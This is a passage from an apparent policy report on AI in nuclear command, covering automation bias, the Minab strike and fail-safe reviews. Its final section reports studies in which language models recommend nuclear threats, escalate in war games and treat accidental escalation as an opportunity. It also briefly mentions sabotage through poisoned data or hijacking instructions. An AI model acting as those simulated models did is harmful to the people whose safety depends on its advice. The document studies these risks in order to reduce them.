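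Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, extended the warning to people, arguing that adding guards at nuclear sites may reduce security. One mistake or one traitor can defeat several guards at once, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, tested these three mechanisms in a computer simulation, which supported two of them, including the first. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought the problem arises in almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

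Suppose one officer checking warnings alone catches 90% of false alarms. Two equally careful officers whose mistakes are unrelated would catch 99%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 60%, together they will catch 84%, and the state will be less safe than with one officer.

High-reliability theorists were more hopeful. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They credited the low number of accidents to leaders who prioritise both safety and performance, a strong culture of reliability, constant learning from mistakes, and redundancy. The command posts that dealt with 147 possible threats in 18 months without a disaster seem to fit this description.

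Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations are not the kind Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the links between its parts. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather. In war, speed competes with safety, and Dulac and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of what can result. The pressure to act fast in a nuclear crisis would be closer to that on the Vincennes than to that on a carrier in peacetime.

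Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because engineers can make a system safer in other ways besides adding redundancy. They can remove hazards, simplify the design and loosen the connections between parts. NORAD took this approach after the June 1980 false alarms by removing the missile count from its line-check message.

The accident record better supports limits on autonomy that remove a possible interaction than limits that add an approval step. For example, a ban on sending drones into a rival's submarine waters removes a possible interaction and adds almost nothing that can fail. An extra approval step adds another person who may rely on everyone else to catch mistakes, though it can still be worth having if that person has time and a separate source of information.

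### The limits of the record

The record does not show how much limits reduce *a*, the risk from a state's own errors. The five best-known nuclear false alarms occurred in 1960, 1979 and 1983, and twice in June 1980. None led to a launch, but even if each had carried a 45% chance of one, all five would pass without a launch about one time in 20. Nobody who has read the files thinks the chance was that high, because they show how officers caught the errors. The number of alarms that passed without a launch adds very little to that confidence.

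The sample is also biased, because researchers can study only alarms that did not end in nuclear war. The same event can be evidence that the safeguards work or that disaster was near. Sagan calls this "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase the Hudson Institute repeats. The June 1980 alarm supports both readings, because the officers reached the right conclusion within minutes, but an aircraft took off after they had cancelled it.

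An unknown number of other cases remain secret. Another false alert, on 28 May 1980, became public only in 2012, and its details were still classified then. NORAD did not keep records of its internal computer faults before June 1980, though its staff thought there were two or three a year. Far less is known about Soviet alarms, and almost nothing about Chinese, Indian or Pakistani ones.

Warning technology has also changed. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Such software might well have prevented the false alarm caused by the moon in 1960. It would not have helped in June 1980, when the sensor data were correct and the error was in the messages.

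People also caused many of these errors. They designed a line check that looked like an attack, wrote the Patriot's broad criteria, and fired from the Gettysburg and the Vincennes. Investigators write reports when a machine is wrong and a person catches it, or when somebody dies. Nobody has counted how often software corrected an operator's error, so the record probably makes people look better than machines at catching mistakes.

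## Whether human approval is a real check

Researchers can measure how often people miss a machine's mistakes by running experiments in which they decide when the machine will be wrong. Accident reports leave out many of these mistakes because nobody notices them. The few experiments that use military tasks suggest that people, especially trained ones, reject most bad advice when they can look at the evidence themselves. In real operations they often can't, and an officer who sees only the machine's conclusion has nothing to check it against. The value of human approval therefore depends mostly on what else the officer knows and how much time there is.

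### How approval becomes empty

A rule that requires human approval can stay in force even when the approval no longer catches errors. One reason is that the software is usually right. Suppose, for illustration, that software labels sightings as hostile or harmless and is right 99% of the time, that an officer working alone is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 sightings they will disagree 108 times, and the software will be right in 99 of those cases. An officer who always defers to the software will catch none of its ten errors, but will still have a much better record than one who always overrules it when they disagree, and will probably be praised for it.

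Experience with reliable software also leads people to trust it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of research on automation bias, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

The software also determines what the officer sees. If a program sorts thousands of images and passes on 20, the officer's approval covers only those 20. If the program then uses them to offer a choice between two strikes, the officer may never consider whether to strike at all. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that opaque recommendations push people towards acting because they look more certain than the evidence justifies.

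At the 80 approvals an hour that Ford cites for Project Maven, an operator has 45 seconds for each target. Supporters of AI in nuclear command hope it will give leaders more time, but some experts at a February 2025 workshop feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). NTI doubts that "meaningful human control" has a clear meaning once people must rely on AI to keep up.

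### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds with no time limit, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

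In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer on an AI's advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice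 score.

These figures do not measure automation bias directly, because they count changes to right and wrong answers alike. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone guessing loses little by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible. A more informative result is that, among people who were poor at the task, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

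Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. To isolate bias, they looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| Result | West Point cadets | Similar civilians |
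|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

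The third row is the most relevant to a nuclear check. It adjusts for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill in the practice rounds. Even cadets who could see the evidence accepted about one wrong recommendation in 12. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better performance, but say they can't prove it. The surveys were also three years apart, and cadets aged about 22 may not behave like the senior officers who would handle a nuclear warning.

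The last two rows show that cadets paid attention to how well others had tested the adviser, while civilians hardly did. This is encouraging, but the "extensively" tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, and responding to such assurances makes an officer safer only if they are true.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds, this figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks. Rejecting good advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and that the crew overrode it.

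The experiment did not test whether people fail to act when the software raises no alarm. Nor did anyone's life depend on the answer.

### How an error travels to a decision

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a US strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so much of what is known comes from officials who spoke to journalists. Their accounts show how an old error can pass through a targeting system even when people have the final say.

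The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the school and the compound and a separate entrance to the school, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The database still listed the site as military.

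*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American planners were using the Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Accounts of the last step differ. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. According to SAN, CNN's sources said that the targeting systems did warn that some records were out of date, and that commanders approved some strikes anyway for "expediency". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers who had not compared current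 satellite photos with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

An extra signature would probably not have helped the commanders. If they had no warning, they needed fresh evidence, such as a new photograph. If they ignored a warning, they needed more time or a rule that made them stop.

A similar error could reach a nuclear decision. In this invented example, two nuclear powers are already in a crisis:

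1. Image-recognition software examines a satellite photograph of a rival's missile base. It mistakes a row of maintenance trucks for mobile launchers leaving the base, and gives this reading an 80% chance of being right.
2. Fusion software combines the reading with an intelligence summary that also says launchers are leaving. The summary's author relied on the same reading, but the software treats the two as independent and raises the chance to 94%.
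3. Planning software takes the launchers' departure as a fact and drafts three responses. One is to attack the launchers with conventional missiles, another is to jam their communications, and the last is to put the country's own nuclear forces on higher alert.
4. A leader approves one of the three.

The jump from 80% to 94% comes from counting the same reading twice. If the launchers were equally likely to leave or stay beforehand, a reading with an 80% chance of being right makes the odds 4 to 1 (80%), and counting it again makes them 16 to 1 (about 94%).

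A rule that only the president may order a nuclear launch would not interrupt this sequence, because none of the three responses is a launch, though any of them could make the rival prepare one. The photograph isn't in the briefing, so the leader has no reason to ask about trucks. The list of responses also doesn't include waiting for another photograph. An effective limit would have to apply earlier, such as by requiring an analyst to examine the photograph before its label enters the shared picture, or by requiring the planning software to always include waiting among its options.

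AI is spreading fastest in these early steps. Scharre and Depp note in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI supported intelligence analysis and planning in the Iran war. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would merge satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Someone could also cause the first error deliberately. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that during the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields circulated online, along with fake audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert.

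*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much each check contributes. It uses the event tree from civil nuclear safety, in which engineers start with a fault, follow each way it could develop, and multiply the probabilities that successive safeguards fail. Suppose that software reports a false threat once a year, backup systems fail to catch the error one time in 100, operators fail to catch it one time in ten, and leaders then act on it one time in 100. The risk of a mistaken strike is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the operators see only the merged picture and catch nothing, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as with no operators.

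Saltini and Pan suggest that states agree to keep the risk of accidental launch below a fixed figure, such as 1 in 10 million a year, and let each state decide how to meet it. American regulators have set a comparable target for large radioactive releases from power reactors. Saltini and Pan concede that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify, and that states may be unable to estimate the total risk with confidence. They still think that trying to estimate it would show that a promise of human control guarantees little.

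### Ways to make the check real

The best-supported design gives the approver a separate source of evidence. Direct sensor feeds allowed American officers to dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes. Kahn and colleagues cite a recent review of automation-bias research, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. But the evidence has to reach the person who decides. In the Minab case, the analyst's note was independent of the targeting database but didn't help because it stayed in another system.

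Researchers have partly tested the idea of showing people how uncertain the software is. The cadets' response to the adviser's testing history suggests that trained people use such information, but nobody in that experiment saw a probability for an individual recommendation. The review also found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. If CNN's sources are right, commanders under pressure may see a warning and proceed anyway. Displaying uncertainty would probably work better alongside a rule, such as one that bars anyone from approving a strike based on a record marked as out of date.

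A second person could also assess the raw data without the machine. The aircraft experiments included a weak version of this, since all participants recorded their own answer before seeing any advice. That may have kept the error rates low, but because everyone did it, we can't tell from the results how much it helped. In the example of the 1,000 sightings, rechecking every disagreement would expose nine of the software's ten errors but would also involve 99 needless rechecks. Intelligence analysts would have time for that over a month, but a warning crew with ten minutes would not. The second person would also need regular practice without the machine, because participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop expected people's skills to fade as they came to rely on it.

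Compulsory delays for nuclear decisions have so far only been proposed. The Rome Declaration, an appeal to stop both the nuclear and the AI arms race, calls for longer decision timelines, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. A delay helps only if new evidence arrives during it or somebody uses the time to look for evidence. It would matter most in a state that plans to launch on warning, but such a state would also find it hardest to accept. A delay would be much less of a disadvantage for a planned strike on a communications satellite, which can often wait an hour.

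Training people to refuse a machine's advice also remains a proposal. The Federation of American Scientists recommends teaching people to think critically about AI under high stress. The cadets' results fit that recommendation, but Kahn and colleagues did not compare cadets who had such training with cadets who had not. Instructors could put wrong recommendations into drills and score officers on how many they catch. The drills would also have to include correct recommendations, or officers might learn to reject everything, and they would need to be kept off live equipment, since test data caused the false alarm of November 1979.

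Software can also help check other software. Agahi suggests using AI to find unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a faulty sensor, and to compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This would give a warning crew more evidence, as long as the checking program shared no data or code with the one it checked.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government can use a nuclear fail-safe review to find out which of its checks work. Reviewers look for ways someone could use a nuclear weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority, and recommend safeguards. NTI says these reviews should be comprehensive, independent and periodic.

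Congress ordered a fail-safe review in its defence act for 2022. The act required the defence secretary to charter an independent committee to examine nuclear weapons, the systems that warn of an attack and assess it, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The review's aims included preventing nuclear use after a false warning, according to an NTI fact sheet. The review ended in 2024, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, and partner organisations have since held workshops on the idea with non-governmental experts from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain.

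In February 2026, NTI and four other groups called on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, possibly through such reviews. Their joint statement, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), stresses that states can do this without negotiation, a treaty or verification. The signatories include a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a retired Pakistani general. A review is one of the easiest kinds of unilateral restraint to defend, because it can reduce a state's own errors without removing any weapons or drones.

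In September 2026, NTI called on every nuclear-armed country to hold reviews that take AI into account. It argued that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. It also wants governments to examine intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, as well as the launch decision. The people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a review would need both groups.

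Reviews can quickly go out of date. The American review ended before the Pentagon used Maven to plan strikes on Iran, and if reviews happen only every few years, the military could replace a model within months of its approval. A major software update would therefore have to trigger at least a partial new review.

Secret safeguards can't reassure a rival. In *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, a white paper for NTI, Williams (2026) proposes that nuclear-armed states publicly describe how they assess the risks of new technology, without revealing their findings. An outside organisation would first collect what is already public and use it to draft a voluntary reporting form. A completed form would show whether a state has a process for finding errors, but not whether the process works.

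### A framework for testing people and machines together

Participants in the February 2025 workshop said the United States had no agreed guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. They also wanted officials to compare each proposal with non-AI alternatives, such as changing doctrine to give leaders more time.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard set of tests for confabulation, automation bias and sabotage. Confabulation occurs when generative AI confidently presents false content. Evaluators would measure it under many realistic conditions, using data like those the system would handle in service, which could be highly classified. To test for automation bias, they would watch operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure. To test for sabotage, such as poisoned training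 data or hidden instructions that hijack the system, specialists would attack both the software and its operators.

Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it, and oversight would be strictest for uses that could directly affect escalation or deterrence. DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear modernisation between the Pentagon and the Department of Energy.

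Testing operators along with the software is the most valuable part of the proposal, because evaluators can't tell from a promise to keep a human in the loop how often that human catches an error. But Strategic Command would be judging systems it wants to use, so an outside body should probably see the results. The proposal also lacks a pass mark. Saltini and Pan's limit of 1 in 10,000,000 a year could serve as one for the whole system, but no series of drills could directly confirm that the system meets it. If operators caught the error in all of 300 independent drills, evaluators could say with 95% confidence only that operators miss fewer than about 1 in 100 errors under those conditions, though they could still use that result in the event tree in place of a guess.

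## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Military staffs have begun to use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and researchers have tested such models in simulated nuclear crises. The more often a model gives dangerous advice, the more depends on the officer who checks it.

When researchers asked models for advice on a single decision, the models almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon, but they recommended threatening to use one in about one in seven answers. In a game that rewarded escalation, models in command of a country went much further. Small changes in wording or settings can make models escalate much more or much less. In the most direct test of such changes as a safeguard, they reduced escalation by up to 57%, but the test used one small model and one scenario.

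### Advice on a single decision

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. Varying the countries and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times in the role of an adviser.

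In one escalation scenario, a rival's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The adviser must choose one of five options: do not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. There is no correct answer. The main score is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. A program that picked options at random would score 40%.

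| Model (developer) | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 36% | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
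| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

The nuclear-option rate ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, so the developer's country explains little of the variation. Gemini chose restraint more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often. A buyer who looked only at Gemini's average would miss its rare choices of nuclear use, which matter most.

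The inconsistency shown in the last column may be the most worrying result for anyone who wants to rely on such advice, because an officer who asks once can't tell whether asking again would produce the opposite answer. Across all models, the five answers to an identical escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

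The nuclear-option rate also depended on which country the model was advising, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. It could still mislead intelligence staff who used a model to play the adversary, because the simulated North Korea would turn to nuclear threats three times as often as the simulated United States in comparable situations. The KGB's VRYAN program reinforced its users' fears in a similar way.

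Wording had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence that called the situation a threat to national survival and another that raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Together, these sentences increased the nuclear-option rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models.

Good behaviour in a crisis did not predict good behaviour elsewhere. Claude's answers on escalation were among the least forceful, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons in nearly all its answers.

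The models declined to answer only six times in the whole experiment, so refusals offered almost no protection. But because the benchmark has no human answers, it can't show whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in 15% of these crises is more aggressive than a human adviser.

### Models in command

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

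On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A points balance called territory tracked who was winning, and a large enough lead ended the game.

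In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning limited use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

AI Frontiers reports that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but that is the share of games in which a model crossed the nuclear threshold at least once, and each game contained about 31 choices. If every choice had a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, about 96% of games would include at least one crossing. Any option above the threshold on Payne's scale also appears to count as a crossing, and some of those options are threats. In one game, Claude described a strategic nuclear threat as "staying below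 actual nuclear use". The share of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. A real leader who did that would face retaliation from whatever enemy forces survived. Under these rules, the models' refusal to make concessions is less surprising.

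Payne also gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament, Gemini chose one, and accidents turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into the other two. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make matters worse and that the totals for each model include them. The objection is sound, so the totals overstate how far the models chose to escalate.

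The accidents do help explain inadvertent escalation, because models sometimes exploited their own accidents instead of trying to correct the impression they had made. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity.

Deadlines had the clearest effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that training the model on people's ratings of its answers gave it a strong tendency to avoid escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other details may have contributed. Still, a test without time pressure would be a poor guide to how such a model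 would advise a president who has ten minutes to decide.

### The first experiments

Payne's work built on two studies from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight countries in a simulated world over 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. Each country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack, and games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

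The other study, *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the game had no nuclear options, and the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. Payne writes that the models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The study is the best evidence that models are more aggressive than people, but it is not direct evidence about nuclear use, and developers have replaced the models of that period several times.

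Jensen and colleagues later asked models the same question repeatedly, which let them measure the unpredictability that Rivera and colleagues had observed. Simulated nuclear use was rare in 2024 but nearly universal in Payne's later games, which used much newer models. This difference suggests that the rules of a game matter at least as much as the age of the model.

### One model, very different results

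*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. Nine models advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a ten-round contest with Beta, which has none. A nuclear launch guarantees victory, and Beta can't retaliate. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version of the prompt 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

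When Alpha was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to write the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Someone drafting a prompt for a military staff would probably not expect an instruction to reason in English to more than double the launch rate.

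Moral language seems to be part of the explanation. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning included moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent notes that this can't establish a cause, since the model produces its reasoning and decision together. Switching languages had little effect on models that launched almost every time, such as GPT-5.2, which launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and situation.

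GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with strikingly different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country, choosing from five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader of a fictional nuclear power | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader of a fictional nuclear power | Crossed the tactical threshold in every game |
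| Touchent | Adviser told to win against an opponent without nuclear weapons | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But no single number can describe how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend nuclear use, and certifying it as safe or dangerous based on any one of these tests would be misleading. A military that wants to know how its own tool behaves has to test it with the prompts, documents and time limits its staff will use.

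### Whether simple changes reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether a few words could make a model more restrained rather than more aggressive. They used a simplified version of the game by Rivera and colleagues, keeping the eight countries, 14 days and 27 actions but only the scenario that begins without a conflict. Mistral-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, played every country.

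They chose the model as a hard test because its developer had done less to train it against harmful output. In the original games, GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings, had escalated more than the others.

The first intervention was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. Elbaum and Panter compared settings of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.01.

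The second was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One addition summarised research on how conflicts escalate. Two others instructed the model to write private thoughts, one on balancing its objectives against the risk of an unwanted reaction and one on ways to de-escalate. The model still chose its own actions in each case.

Elbaum and Panter scored each action for escalation, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack, and averaged the scores for each country. They ran each version ten times.

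| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts on balancing aims and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The lowest temperature setting and the de-escalation prompt each reduced violent actions by over 80%, and posturing, such as shows of military strength, by over 40%. Escalation still occurred with either change, but the average score on the last day was about 6.6, compared with 11.1 in the original version. Giving the models information about escalation helped much less than telling them to think about avoiding it.

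Nuclear attacks disappeared with the de-escalation prompt, but they had already been rare without it. They averaged 0.08 per country per game in the original version, or about six across all ten games. That is too few to show that the prompt prevents nuclear use, especially if several occurred in the same game.

Lowering the temperature is the less reliable of the two changes because it only makes a model more consistent. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1.0, a model has a 60% chance of holding back and a 40% chance of making a threat, and that the choice depends on a single word. At 0.5, the chance of holding back rises to 69%, and at 0.01 the model is practically certain to hold back. But if it had started with a 60% chance of making a threat, it would be practically certain to make one at 0.01. Mistral-7B apparently leaned towards milder actions in this scenario, but a model under a deadline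 might not.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging but can't support so broad a conclusion. They tested only one model in one scenario, as they acknowledge, and their score measures escalation but not whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that did nothing useful would score very well. They also point out that governments sometimes want to escalate.

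The experiment also provides little evidence about unilateral restraint, because all eight countries ran on the same model with the same changes. It shows what may happen when every country accepts a limit. GPT-5.2's record in Payne's games without a deadline comes closest to a test of unilateral restraint. In those games, its opponents came to predict its restraint and exploited it. That record is weak evidence about real rivals, because Payne's rules automatically penalized the milder side.

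The experiment also did not test bounded autonomy in the strict sense. Both changes affected what the model tended to do, but its authority stayed the same and no person approved its actions. A stricter test would remove the model's most dangerous options or require a human decision before any attack. Elbaum and Panter suggest adding human decision-makers at critical moments in future games.

Another simple limit would be for staff to ask their model every question five times and forward a nuclear recommendation only if all five answers were nuclear. In the benchmark, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts where the five runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options, so this rule would have blocked at least that share. It would block a smaller share from a more consistent model such as Gemini, and it doesn't distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. But it costs almost nothing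 and, unlike a prompt, doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

### From games to real advice

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, warn against reading these games as forecasts of war. They argue that a game between models provides data about models but very little about how human leaders would behave. This is a strong objection to using models in place of human players. It matters less here, because a government that takes advice from a model needs to know how the model behaves.

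Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of the published writing they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it. If they are right, models may repeat nuclear threats that governments did not fully believe themselves.

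The experiments differ most from real use in letting models decide rather than advise. Payne, Rivera and colleagues, and Elbaum and Panter all let models act without human approval, which no government proposes for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to follow a machine's advice against it. That may well be true of a president considering a launch, but it is less reassuring about the staff who prepare the options, since even the West Point cadets accepted some wrong advice. None of these experiments measured what people do after a model recommends a nuclear threat.

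The multiple-choice format probably distorts the results as well. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all subjects, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Human staff can ask for more information or call an ally, which the original five options did not allow. A deployed tool would also draw on its own documents and instructions, and might behave better or worse than the plain model.

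Finally, nothing real was at stake in these simulations. Touchent presented the decision as a board game, partly because some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, while Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences. Neither approach can reproduce a crisis, and a model that behaves well in every test may meet a situation no tester thought of. This is a good reason to limit a model's task as well as its wording, for example by letting it summarise reports and list options, including waiting, but not recommend a nuclear threat.

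## Whether the less automated side becomes vulnerable

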